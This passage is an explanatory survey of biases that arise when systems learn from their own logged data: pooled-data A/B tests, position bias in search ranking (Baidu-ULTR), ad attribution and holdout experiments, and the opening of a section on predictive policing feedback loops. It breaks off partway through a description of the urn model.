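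Pooling data doesn't always make a test pick the wrong algorithm. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows when it does for several standard bandit algorithms. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too little, it benefits from the other's data and the test picks the wrong winner. For instance, an algorithm that always takes the action with the best record so far has a total loss that keeps growing when it runs alone, but stays bounded when it shares data with one that explores. If the worse algorithm explores too much, the test still picks the right winner.

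They also propose a check that fits the normal practice of gradually giving the apparent winner more traffic. If the site's overall average falls as the winner's share grows, the verdict is suspect. In the example, raising B's share of users from 50% to 90% would lower the average from 61 minutes to 60.2.

Brennan and colleagues found suggestive evidence of data leaking between the two versions in a test on a live recommender with millions of users. The treatment promoted recently published content. The test assigned whole countries to one version or the other, but both versions learned from shared data. Among countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content rose more where people's viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries. In the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. Leaking data would produce this pattern, but countries with similar tastes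 might also have shifted towards recent content together for another reason. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof, and it doesn't measure how much the leak distorted the test's result.

Three designs limit the leak, but each has a drawback. Giving each version only its own users' data stops the leak completely, but both versions then learn from less data. This harms the version that depends more on data, so the third row of the table still understates A's advantage. A stricter design also divides the videos between the versions, which leaves each with a smaller catalogue. Assigning whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one version keeps most of the learning inside a group without discarding data, but it leaves fewer independent units to compare, which widens the margin of error. In Brennan and colleagues' main simulations,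 dividing both users and items removed the most bias and grouping removed the least, though the order depended on the algorithms and settings. Companies can also switch all users back and forth between versions, but as Li and colleagues note, a purchase made under one version may result from a recommendation by the other.

A compromise is to share with each version only the data it might have produced itself. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BAFF*, at a Korean firm that bids for advertising space. Their filter keeps a record from the other model only if the two models would have ranked the advertisement and set the bid similarly enough. They first ran a new model alone for two days to get a reference version free of the old model's data. Then the old and new models shared the traffic for two days, and they trained four more versions on different selections from the joint log.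 All five versions then served equal shares of users for three days.

Clicks cost 19.6 units of local currency each under the reference version, 9.7 under the version trained on pooled data, and 10.7 under the one trained on separate data. Under two filtered versions, they cost 20.0 and 24.9. The goal was to match the reference, so the low prices count as errors. The test covered one advertiser, and the margins are wide: 13 to 32 for the reference and 6 to 20 for the pooled version. Contamination can't fully explain the errors, because the version trained on separate data had none and its price was almost as far from the reference. That version had trained on half as much traffic as the reference, and on different days.

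In all of YouTube's tests except the exploration experiment, Chen and colleagues trained both models on pooled data from the full traffic. Because the test groups were small, the old model had generated almost all of that data. The model with importance weights proposed many more neglected videos, but its few users supplied little new data about them. If such data would have improved later recommendations, the test could not measure that benefit, and the flat result for view time may understate how much the correction helped once everyone had it.

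## Search rankings trained on clicks: Baidu

People click on the first search result more often than on the fifth, partly because it is usually better and partly because it comes first, an effect called position bias. A ranker, the program that orders the results, can learn from clicks which pages people want. But if it gives every click equal weight, it credits the top page for clicks it got because of its position, and ranks it first again. According to *Document Similarity Enhanced IPS Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), a ranker trained this way can exaggerate the bias it learned.

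YouTube's engineers corrected for how often the old system had shown each video. A search engine also has to correct for whether users looked at each result on the page, because the log shows no click both when nobody looked at a result and when everybody rejected it. This is a form of selective observation.

Most corrections start from the examination model, which assumes that people click on a result if they look at it and it seems relevant:

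$$P(\text{click on } d \text{ at position } k) = P(\text{look at position } k) \times P(d \text{ seems relevant})$$

Suppose a search engine answers the same query 1,000 times, always with pages A, B and C in that order (the numbers are invented):

| Page | Position | Clicks | Probability of a look | Clicks divided by that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 300 | 1.0 | 300 |
| B | 2 | 240 | 0.6 | 400 |
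| C | 3 | 150 | 0.3 | 500 |

A ranks first by raw clicks, but C ranks first by corrected clicks. The correction is inverse propensity weighting, but the propensity is now the probability that a user looked at the result rather than the probability that the system chose it.

An ordinary click log doesn't record where people looked, so the engine has to work out the fourth column, which it can do by swapping results. Suppose it swaps A and B for another 1,000 searches, and A gets 180 clicks instead of 300. A is as relevant as before, so people must look at the second position 180/300 = 0.6 times as often as at the first. In a further 1,000 searches, the engine swaps B and C, and B's clicks fall from 240 to 120. People therefore look at the third position half as often as at the second, or 0.3 times as often as at the first. Swapping gives only ratios, so if people looked at the first position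 80% of the time, all three pages would be a quarter more relevant than the table implies, but in the same order.

### Four corrections on a real search log

Researchers had mostly tested such corrections on simulated clicks, often generated by the same model of behaviour that the corrections assume. The Chinese search engine Baidu then released a log of 1.2 billion real searches from April 2022, described in *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2022). For a separate set of 7,008 queries, experts graded almost 400,000 results from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect). The rankers in the test learned from the clicks and were scored against the experts' grades.

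The score is discounted cumulative gain,

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{G_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $G_i$ is a weight that rises with the grade of the result in position $i$. A result counts fully in first position, 63% in second and 29% in tenth.

A naive ranker that ignored position scored 6.17. Four rankers with corrections scored between 6.18 and 6.24, but these differences were well within the naive ranker's variation from run to run. The best of the four, the dual learning algorithm, learns relevance and position bias together and uses each to correct the other. It led noticeably only on frequent queries, with 9.15 against 8.81.

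Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on this result when they repeated the work in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. They found that putting the graded results in random order scores 6.69, better than all five rankers. More than a fifth of the logged results were placeholders, such as a box of related searches. The inverse propensity method had also used viewing probabilities from a software toolkit instead of estimates from Baidu's log.

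Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) report a similar problem in *THUIR at WSDM Cup 2023 Task 1*, which describes their entry in a competition that used the same data. Their click-trained language model got steadily better at predicting clicks, but its ranking score stayed at about 7. They came to suspect a bug in the official code. BM25, a 1990s formula that scores how well a page's words match the query, got 9.42 without any training on clicks.

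### The re-examination

Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and trained on about 1.8 million searches. They compared six corrections with otherwise identical uncorrected rankers, tuned them all, and ran each five times. They also varied two things unrelated to position bias.

The rankers differed in their input and their loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. Some rankers got a numerical summary of the query and page from Baidu's released language model, some got one from a model that Hager and colleagues had trained, and some got traditional measures such as the BM25 score. A pointwise loss measures the error for each result separately, while a listwise loss compares all the results on a page. LambdaRank compares pairs of results and gives more weight to pairs whose order affects the ranking score most.

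All the pointwise corrections improved click prediction. With Baidu's language model, the average penalty for wrong predictions (the negative log-likelihood) fell from 0.246 to between 0.228 and 0.230. The scores against the experts' grades hardly moved:

| Loss function | Correction | Baidu's language model | Own language model | Traditional measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 6.11 | 7.55 | 6.76 |
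| Pointwise | Best of three | 6.26 | 7.66 | 6.73 |
| Listwise | None | 6.39 | 7.84 | 7.44 |
| Listwise | Best of two | 6.38 | 7.89 | 7.52 |
| LambdaRank | None | 6.57 | 8.23 | 7.81 |
| LambdaRank | The only one | 6.55 | 8.22 | 7.76 |

The largest gain from a correction is 0.15, even when the best one is picked each time. Replacing the pointwise loss with LambdaRank, without any correction, adds between 0.46 and 1.05. Replacing Baidu's language model with the team's own adds at least 1.4. Researchers who changed the loss function and added a correction at the same time could easily credit the correction with the gain from the new loss function.

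BM25 alone scored 9.54 in this test, higher than any ranker in the table. The rankers in the last column used the BM25 score as an input, so returning that score unchanged would have scored higher than training on clicks did.

Hager and colleagues also trained six language models from scratch with different losses. Here the corrections had large but inconsistent effects. With a pointwise loss, one correction raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, and another lowered it to 6.30. The best model scored 8.48 using a listwise loss without correction, and adding either of two corrections lowered the score, to 7.80 or 7.45. With only one model per method, it is hard to know how much of this was chance.

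### Experts' grades and users' clicks

Zou and colleagues suggested that clicks from a well-performing search engine may have less position bias than the corrections assume, so that the corrections overshoot. But Hager and colleagues estimated the bias in four ways, three of them using results that had appeared in more than one position, and found a strong bias towards the top of the page each time.

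The experts and the users may have wanted different things. The experts followed an 80-page guideline that generally ranked up-to-date pages above authoritative ones. Zou and colleagues concede that people with medical questions may prefer the authoritative page. If users and experts disagree often enough, a ranker could serve users better without scoring any higher on the experts' ratings.

The experts also graded different results from the ones users saw. The log contains only displayed results, usually the top ten. The experts graded results from as far down as the 990th position and rated more than half of the results they graded as bad. A ranker trained on clicks gets few examples of very bad pages, and matching words may be a good way to filter those out. Only 13% of the graded queries occur in the training log.

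In *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, De Haan and Hager (2024) trained a ranker on the experts' grades to test how well the inputs could support ranking. It scored 0.539 on a version of the measure where a perfect order gets 1. With the same kinds of input, a naive click-trained ranker scored 0.366 and a corrected one 0.375, against 0.317 for random order. So the inputs contain enough information for much better rankings by the experts' standard. The comparison doesn't show whether disagreement or the different selection of results matters more, because the expert-trained ranker learned from both the experts' preferences and their selection. Clicks on the queries the experts graded would help separate the two.

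### When clicks can separate position from relevance

A further possibility is that the log doesn't contain the information a correction needs. A model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values fits the observable data. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) work out when this holds for two-tower models in *Unidentified and Confounded?* These models, common in industry, consist of two neural networks. One estimates relevance from the query and page, and the other estimates the effect of position. The model adds the two numbers and converts the sum into a click probability:

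$$P(\text{click}) = \sigma(\theta_k + \gamma_{q,d}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the effect of position $k$, and $\gamma_{q,d}$ is the relevance of page $d$ to query $q$. After training, the search engine uses only the relevance part.

If we add some amount $\Delta_k$ to the effect of position $k$ and subtract it from the relevance of every page shown there, the sums and the predicted clicks stay the same. If every page always appears in the same position, each position can have its own $\Delta_k$, and we can't tell from the log which values are right. In the invented example without swaps, people might look at all three positions equally, with A, B and C relevant to 30%, 24% and 15% of them. That account fits the clicks as well as the one in the table, but reverses the pages' order of relevance.

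A page that appears in both positions 1 and 2 has the same relevance in each, so the same amount must have been subtracted in both, and $\Delta_1 = \Delta_2$. Another page seen in positions 2 and 3 gives $\Delta_2 = \Delta_3$. If such links connect all the positions, the same amount was subtracted everywhere, which doesn't affect the order of the results. This doesn't require any single page to appear in every position. If the engine in the example had swapped only A and B, position 3 would have no link to the others. C's relevance could then be anything from 15%, if everyone looks at position 3, to 100%, if only 15% do.

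Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Identifiability Matters* that the examination model can recover relevance, up to a common factor, if and only if the positions are connected in this way. They also simulated a log whose positions fell into two unconnected groups. Three standard corrections predicted its clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.83 with true relevance. One well-chosen swap, given enough clicks, raised the correlations to at least 0.98. Treating two neighbouring positions as equally visible, which needs no new data, gave a correlation of 0.975.

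Real logs can fail the test when a model corrects for more than position. In TianGong-ST, another search log, Chen, Liu and colleagues treated every combination of position and result type as a separate condition and found that the conditions formed 2,900 unconnected groups.

Swaps aren't always necessary. Most rankers compute relevance from features of the query and page, so two similar pages in different positions can do the work of one page that moved. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that

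$$|\Delta_k - \Delta_{k'}| \le 2L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the features of a page at each position and $L$ limits how steeply the relevance estimate can change. The closer the two pages, the less freedom remains. In simulations with a million searches, models of this kind recovered the position effects even from an old ranker that never varied its order. But a model with many features will find fewer similar pages, and a very flexible network can give similar pages quite different relevance.

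### Does a good old ranker hide relevance?

Some researchers blame the quality of the old ranker. If it puts the most relevant pages at the top, position and relevance are correlated, and a model may attribute clicks to position that the pages got because they were relevant. *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) proposes to correct this by modelling how the old ranker placed its results.

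De Haan and Hager found that Baidu's old ranker, as far as they could reconstruct it, was better than random, so the problem could arise. But the ordinary two-tower model scored 0.375, higher than both an adapted version of that correction (0.366) and another correction that randomly switches off the position part during training (0.369). The ordinary model did no worse on queries that the old ranker had handled well.

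The 2025 analysis explains why correlation between pages and positions is harmless on its own. If a two-tower model is identifiable and can represent users' behaviour exactly, the true parameters leave no systematic error for any page in any position. The old ranker affects how much weight each combination gets in training, because it determines how often that combination appears in the log, but with no systematic errors to weight, this doesn't bias the estimates.

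A model that can't represent the behaviour is more vulnerable. Suppose the old ranker put fresh pages first, and the new model has no information about freshness. Fresh pages get more clicks than the model predicts, mostly in first position, so training raises its estimate of how much first position adds to clicks. The spurious credit now goes to the position, and the correction for position takes too much away from the pages shown there.

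Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke produced this error in simulations by withholding 36 of 136 features from the new model or by fitting a linear model to non-linear behaviour. The less the old ranker varied its order, the larger the error was. The error was just as large when the old ranker put the worst pages first, so it came from the ranker's consistent placement of pages, not its quality. Some earlier simulations created a "good" ranker by sorting pages by the experts' grades, which gave it information that the new model lacked.

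In the simulations, weighting each logged result by the inverse of its probability of appearing in that position removed the old ranker's influence, as long as the order sometimes varied. The weighting did not remove the error that came from the model itself. Such weights can also vary greatly, as they did at YouTube.

For Baidu, Hager and colleagues considered a lack of identifiability "rather unlikely", because their four estimates of position bias agreed. They also noted that Baidu probably moved results for reasons the log doesn't record, not at random. In the invented example, the engine might show A first to people in the city where A's shop is, and second to everyone else. A would then get fewer clicks in second position partly because fewer of those people want it, and the estimate of 0.6 would be too low. All four methods could share this kind of error, since they used the same log.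 Randomly swapping results on a small share of searches would show whether they do.

The examination model may also be too simple. People who find what they want in the first result often stop reading, so whether they look at the third depends on the results above it. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke built software for models that account for this and reported in *CLAX* (2025) that such models can rank better than two-tower models. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) argues that most corrections still combine all of users' habits into one number per result, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from users' trust in the search engine.

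## Advertising systems credited with purchases that would have happened anyway

Many of the people who click on advertisements were going to buy anyway. This problem differs from the one with search results, where clicks are hard to interpret because people look at the top of the page first.

Advertisers often measure success by last-click attribution, which credits a purchase to the last ad the buyer clicked within a set period, commonly seven days. A system can learn from these records who buys after clicking, but not whether the ad changed their decision. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer explain in *Close Enough?* (2022) that Facebook's auction for ad space factors in the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and the estimated probability that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as buying. People who are already close to buying have a high estimated probability, so they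 tend to see the ad, and their purchases are recorded as further successes.

Suppose a bicycle shop shows its ad to 10,000 recent visitors to its website and to 10,000 people who have never visited it:

| Audience | Buyers without the ad | Buyers with the ad | Buyers who clicked the ad first (attributed) | Extra buyers (caused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent visitors | 800 | 850 | 400 | 50 |
| New people | 50 | 150 | 120 | 100 |

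Recent visitors are more than three times as valuable as new people when judged by attributed purchases, but only half as valuable when judged by caused purchases. The confounder is the intention to buy a bicycle. If the system moves the whole budget to recent visitors and finds another 10,000 who behave the same way, attributed purchases rise from 520 to 800 while caused purchases fall from 150 to 100.

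### eBay switches off its search ads

In 2012 eBay tested its search advertising by switching parts of it off. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2014), by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, three economists at eBay's research lab, describes the test. eBay paid search engines only when someone clicked, so it spent more where people were more interested in buying, whether or not the ads had created that interest.

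The clearest case was searches that included eBay's own name, such as "ebay shoes". In March 2012 eBay stopped advertising on these searches at Yahoo and Microsoft but continued at Google. Clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay fell 5.6%, but most of that drop was seasonal. With Google's traffic as a comparison, the loss was 0.5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who wanted to reach eBay clicked the free link instead of the paid one.

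Other searches, such as "used gibson les paul" (a guitar), could plausibly bring in people who hadn't thought of eBay. eBay stopped its Google ads for these searches for 60 days in 68 of the 210 US media markets. The team drew candidate markets at random, then used an algorithm to divide them into test and control markets with similar sales histories, so the choice was not purely random.

Sales to people who had clicked a Google ad in the previous 24 hours fell by more than 72% in the test markets. Last-click attribution had credited the ads with all of those sales, but total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues compared the test markets with the rest of the country before and after the switch and estimated that the ads increased sales by 0.66%, with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points.

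A simple regression of revenue on ad spending, using data from before the test, implied a return on investment of 4,173%. Controlling for market and date reduced this to 1,632%. The experiment gave −63%, meaning that each dollar of advertising brought in about 37 cents of revenue.

The 95% confidence interval for the experimental return runs from −124% to −3%, which includes no effect on revenue (−100%) but narrowly excludes breaking even (0%). To break even, the ads would have had to increase revenue by about 1.8%. The exclusion of breaking even is fragile because eBay's actual spending was confidential, and the calculation uses a public estimate of $51 million a year. If the true figure was more than about 3% lower, the interval would include breaking even. The contrast with the regressions doesn't depend on such details.

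The ads did cause some clicks, since clicks on free links replaced fewer than half of the lost ad clicks. Google's own researchers had found that 89% of ad clicks across many advertisers would not have happened without the ads. At eBay, though, the extra clicks led to few extra purchases. An advertiser who ran a perfect experiment but counted clicks instead of purchases could still overestimate the ads' value.

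The effect was small on average but varied between customers. The ads brought in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year, but had no detectable effect on people who bought more often. The effect was also larger for people who had gone longer without buying, and was clear for those who hadn't bought anything in over a year. Blake and colleagues conclude that search ads work by telling people about products they didn't know a company sold.

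Frequent buyers accounted for most of the sales attributed to the ads. Even people who bought more than 50 items a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking an ad. A system that learned from attributed sales would therefore get most of its reward from the customers who least needed an ad.

The findings cover only short-term sales at a company most Americans already knew. A new shop that doesn't appear in the free search results might benefit much more from search ads.

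### How a randomised holdout works

A randomised holdout is a randomly chosen group that is not shown the ads, to show what would have happened without them. eBay's test was similar but withheld ads from whole markets. A platform that can recognise its users can randomly choose individual users instead, which gives it far more units to compare.

Many people in the group eligible to see an ad never do, because they don't visit the site or because another ad wins the auction. Those who do see it are more active online and more likely to buy, so comparing them with the whole holdout group would overstate the ad's effect. Some early tests therefore showed the holdout group a charity's ad and compared only the people who saw either ad. Braun and Schwartz point out in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024) that this doesn't solve the problem, because the platform also chooses a suitable audience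 for the charity's ad.

Facebook's Conversion Lift tool randomly assigns users to a test group, typically 90% of them, or to a holdout group. For people in the holdout group, the ad enters auctions as usual, but if it wins, Facebook shows the runner-up, which is the ad they would have seen if the campaign had not existed. The tool compares everyone in the two groups for whom the ad entered at least one auction, whether or not they saw it. Advertisers pay nothing extra, since Facebook covers the small difference between the two ads' prices.

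The difference between the groups is an average over many people who never saw the ad. Dividing by the share of the test group who saw it gives the effect on those people:

$$\text{effect on viewers} = \frac{\bar Y_{\text{test}} - \bar Y_{\text{holdout}}}{\text{share of the test group who saw the ad}}$$

This assumes that being in the test group changes a person's purchases only through the ad. Lift is the effect as a percentage of what the viewers would have bought without the ad.

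In a hypothetical campaign, 1.00% of the test group and 0.96% of the holdout buy something, and 77% of the test group see the ad. The ad therefore raises the purchase rate among viewers by $0.04/0.77$, or about 0.052 percentage points. If 1.10% of viewers buy something, about 1.048% would have done so without the ad, so the lift is 5%. It also follows that only 0.67% of the people in the test group who don't see the ad buy anything. An analyst without a holdout, comparing viewers with non-viewers, would report a lift of 65%.

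Holdouts need to be large because ads usually have small effects. In the Facebook experiments that Gordon and colleagues studied, the median size was about 7.4 million people, yet a quarter of the comparisons had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10% lift. Advertisers also lose any sales the ad would have produced among people in the holdout, which is one reason companies look for substitutes for holdouts.

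### Adjusting for 5,000 facts about each user

A platform that knows enough about its users might be able to correct the comparison between viewers and non-viewers without a holdout. Gordon and colleagues tested this on 663 pairs of test and holdout groups from experiments that American advertisers began between November 2019 and March 2020. They estimated the lift from the test groups alone, then compared the estimates with the experimental results.

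They had more than 5,000 features, including age, gender, number of friends, recent activity, interests, and what each person had done on the advertiser's website in the previous month. They also had Facebook's estimate of how likely each person was to respond, made when the ad first entered an auction for that person.

One method, stratified propensity score matching, used a neural network to predict each person's probability of seeing the ad. It sorted people into 100 groups, each spanning one percentage point of that probability, and compared viewers with non-viewers within each group. The other, double machine learning, added a second network to predict what each person would do. Like the doubly robust estimator in the YouTube section, it used each model to correct errors in the other. It applied each model only to people who weren't in its training data, so that overfitting wouldn't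 bias the result.

The median lifts in the 2022 version of the study were as follows:

| Outcome | Experiment | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

In the version that Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer published in 2023, the median errors were 115, 107 and 62 percentage points of lift, against true median lifts of 28%, 19% and 6%. For example, if an ad increased page views by 28% and the estimate was 143%, the error would be 115 points. The median errors are larger than the gaps in the table partly because some estimates were much too low, and underestimates don't cancel overestimates when errors are measured by size alone.

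Both adjustment methods usually came closer to the truth than a raw comparison of viewers and non-viewers. But double machine learning removed at least 80% of the raw comparison's error in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of outcome, and an advertiser could not tell which cases those were without running the experiment.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Whether someone sees an ad depends on whether it enters an auction, whether it wins, and whether the person scrolls far enough. The first two depend on competing bids and on predictions that the system keeps updating. Platforms typically don't store this information for later analysis. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, so storing all of it would be expensive.

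This explanation is plausible, but the study couldn't test it without auction records. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a bidding system that recorded every opportunity to bid. The estimate from those records matched the result of an experiment. More such comparisons would show whether better logs are enough on a platform as complicated as Facebook.

### Two ads, two audiences

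Advertisers also use platforms' A/B tests to find out which of two ads is better. These tests randomly decide which ad each person may see, but the platform's algorithm then decides who actually sees it, choosing a suitable audience for each ad. The two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery. Unlike the pooled training data that can distort tests of recommenders, divergent delivery affects the outcome even if neither version learns from the other.

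Braun and Schwartz give the example of a landscaper who tests whether to present gardens of native plants as attractive or as good for the environment. The ad platform's algorithm may show the "attractive" ad mostly to people who like crafts and the "environment" ad mostly to people who like nature. Suppose, to add some numbers, that the "attractive" ad gets clicks from 2% of craft lovers and 6% of nature lovers, and the "environment" ad from 1% and 5%. If craft lovers are 80% of the first ad's audience and 20% of the second's, the overall click rates are 2.8% for the "attractive" ad and 4.2% for the "environment" ad. The landscaper would then choose the "environment" ad, even though it does worse with both groups.

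Braun and Schwartz came across the problem in 2018, when they tested job advertisements for the City of Detroit on Facebook. They targeted all 14 ads at people aged 18 to 40 living near the city. Women made up 52.2% of the people who got ads for a domestic violence officer, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who got ads with a male patrol officer in the foreground. The two charity ads in the test also reached different audiences. Women made up 57.0% of the audience for one about school attendance and 50.8% for one about a sports league.

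Gender differences this small could not distort the results much, and an analyst could correct for them. The concern is that the algorithm also selects people by characteristics the advertiser never sees. The Detroit test had a holdout for every ad, so each ad's lift is correct for the people chosen to see it, but the difference between two ads' lifts still mixes the effect of the ads with the effect of their audiences.

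Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, most of them employees of Facebook's parent company, Meta, replied in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025). They compared the audiences in 3,204 lift tests, which have a holdout, and 181,890 A/B tests, which don't. They used 14 ordinary characteristics, such as age and phone type, and the 72 numbers that Meta's ad system uses to summarise each user's behaviour and interests.

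| | Lift tests | A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with a statistically significant difference (5% expected by chance) | 5% | 25% |
| Comparisons with a difference above 0.2 standard deviations | 0.16% | 22% |

So Meta's data support the critics' claim about A/B tests but show that lift tests don't have the same problem. The disagreement is about what an A/B test is for. Burtch and colleagues argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because an advertiser wants to know how each ad will perform when the algorithm delivers it as usual. That is a fair answer for someone who only wants to pick an ad for Facebook, but it doesn't help the landscaper, who wants to use the result for brochures and shop signs, or a psychologist who wants to know which message is more persuasive.

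Burtch and colleagues also acknowledge that Meta's A/B tests count only purchases attributed to the ads, so even an advertiser can't use them to tell which ad causes more purchases. In the bicycle example, if the algorithm delivered one ad to recent visitors and another to new people, the first would win the test by 400 purchases to 120, even though it caused half as many purchases as the second.

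Burtch and colleagues also looked for settings that make the audiences more alike. In tests that gave both ads the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding rules, 14.4% of differences still exceeded 0.2 standard deviations when the goal was purchases or similar actions. The figure was 5.1% when the goal was awareness, where the algorithm is set to reach many people rather than find likely buyers. Only three tests also used a single still image per ad and showed it to each person about once, and none of their differences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 17 older tests with the same settings, about 3% of the differences in the 72 summary numbers did. A new test with five ads, which also fixed where on Facebook they appeared, showed no sign of imbalance.

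These few tests suggest that careful settings can remove most of the problem, but outside experimenters can compare the ads' audiences only by age and gender. Burtch and colleagues advise them to distrust a test if any difference in either has a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) above 1.5, and warn that passing this check doesn't guarantee balance in anything else. The recommended settings also turn off the search for likely buyers, so the winning ad may not be the one that sells most in an ordinary campaign.

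Braun and Schwartz don't expect platforms to offer a fully balanced test. They argue in the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) that platforms exist to maximise ad performance and have little incentive to let advertisers separate the effect of an ad from the effect of targeting.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Few advertisers will run a holdout for every campaign. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, propose using past experiments to predict what a holdout would have shown. They treat each past campaign as one training example and train a model to predict its experimental result, and they no longer try to correct the comparison between individual people.

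The model's inputs include details known before the campaign, such as its budget and target audience. They also include figures available only afterwards, such as how many people saw the ad, how many bought something, and how many bought after clicking. An analyst trying to estimate an effect by adjusting for differences between users would normally avoid these later figures, because the ad influences them. Here the experiments have already measured the effects, so an input only has to help predict them. If last-click attribution consistently credited travel ads with twice as many purchases as they caused, the model could learn to halve that number.

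Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 2,226 results from 998 pairs of test and holdout groups at Meta. There were more results than pairs because most experiments measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how many outcomes the ads caused per dollar spent. They measured its accuracy by $R^2$ on campaigns it had not trained on. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

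| Information used | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click count, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Model with facts known before the campaign | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the total number of outcomes | 0.46 |
| The same, plus the seven-day last-click count | 0.85 |
| All available information | 0.88 |

The last-click count is the worst predictor in the table when taken at face value, but the most useful addition to the model. On average, it was a third higher than the number of outcomes the ads caused, with an overstatement of about 20% in e-commerce, 50% in retail and 100% in travel. Yet it ranked campaigns in nearly the right order, so a model that learned how much to reduce the count could predict well.

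The model improved decisions less than it improved $R^2$. Gordon and colleagues imagined an advertiser who calls a campaign a success if it causes more than a certain number of outcomes per dollar. Depending on the threshold and the type of outcome, classifications based on the model differed from those based on the experiment in 8% to 12% of campaigns, compared with 12% to 20% for the last-click count. Most of the last-click count's errors were failures classified as successes, while the model's errors were split more evenly between false successes and false failures.

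The headline figure of 0.88 may also be somewhat too high. The model's inputs and the experimental results came from the same people, so a chance excess of purchases in the test group would raise both. Gordon and colleagues expect this to matter little with millions of people per experiment, but they couldn't rule it out with their data.

A larger concern is that the model is less accurate for advertisers and periods outside its training data. For advertisers missing from the training data, $R^2$ fell to 0.72. For small advertisers, it was 0.30 when the model was trained only on larger ones, although that test had just 55 results from small advertisers. A model trained on 2019 campaigns scored 0.60 on campaigns from 2020, compared with 0.81 for one trained on other 2020 campaigns. All the experiments began within the same four months, so the relationship between the inputs and the true effect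 can change quickly, perhaps because of Christmas shopping. A platform would need to continue running experiments to keep such a model accurate.

The results may not carry over to search advertising either. Someone who buys after clicking an ad on Facebook was often not looking for the product, whereas someone who types "ebay shoes" into a search engine and clicks the first link almost certainly was. The last-click count, which gave the model most of its accuracy at Meta, could therefore be much less informative on a search engine.

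### Optimising for caused purchases

Even if the report is corrected after a campaign, the ad system still looks for people who are likely to buy. Since 2025, Meta has offered a setting called Incremental Attribution that lets advertisers have the system pursue purchases it predicts the ad will cause. In the bicycle example, a system that predicted these correctly would move the budget towards new people. Gordon and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, write that Meta developed the setting independently and that it uses an approach similar to theirs, with a model trained on many past experiments.

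Their model accurately predicted the effects of campaigns that had already run, but that is not evidence that the setting works, because Meta's model also influences who sees the ads. If Meta's model sends ads to a different kind of person, the relationship it learned from earlier campaigns may no longer hold. It could then give spurious credit to people whose purchases it merely predicts badly, and only new holdouts would reveal the error.

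An advertiser can check the setting by running a lift test on a campaign that uses it, but Meta assigns the groups and calculates the results of that test too. In November 2020 Facebook disclosed that a bug in its experiment software had given advertisers wrong figures for about a year. For a more independent check, an advertiser can use eBay's method of switching ads off in a random selection of regions and comparing total sales in its own accounts. This method has a wider margin of error because there are far fewer regions than users.

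## Patrols sent where earlier patrols found crime

A police force usually can't count the drug deals on a street it doesn't patrol, whereas an advertiser can still count purchases by people who weren't shown an ad. Police learn of a crime when a resident reports it or an officer comes across it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) calls these reported and discovered incidents. Discovered incidents are the clearest example of selective observation, because officers can discover crime only where they are.

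A new police strategy can by itself greatly change arrest records. Isaac (2018) reports in *Human in the Loop* that New York police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003. Between those years, the department adopted a strategy of pursuing minor offences and moved its marijuana enforcement from transit and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. Measured by these arrests, marijuana use would appear to have risen about twentyfold.

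Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where patrols should go next. PredPol, a prominent American product, divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. The expected crime rate in box $r$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the box's constant background rate. Each incident recorded there at an earlier time $t_i$ adds to the expected rate. The constant $\theta$ sets the size of this addition, and $\omega$ sets how quickly it fades. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an objection to the analogy: there are seismographs everywhere, so they pick up an earthquake wherever it happens. Police officers are not everywhere.

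### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues reduce the problem to one patrol, two areas and an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the patrol to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
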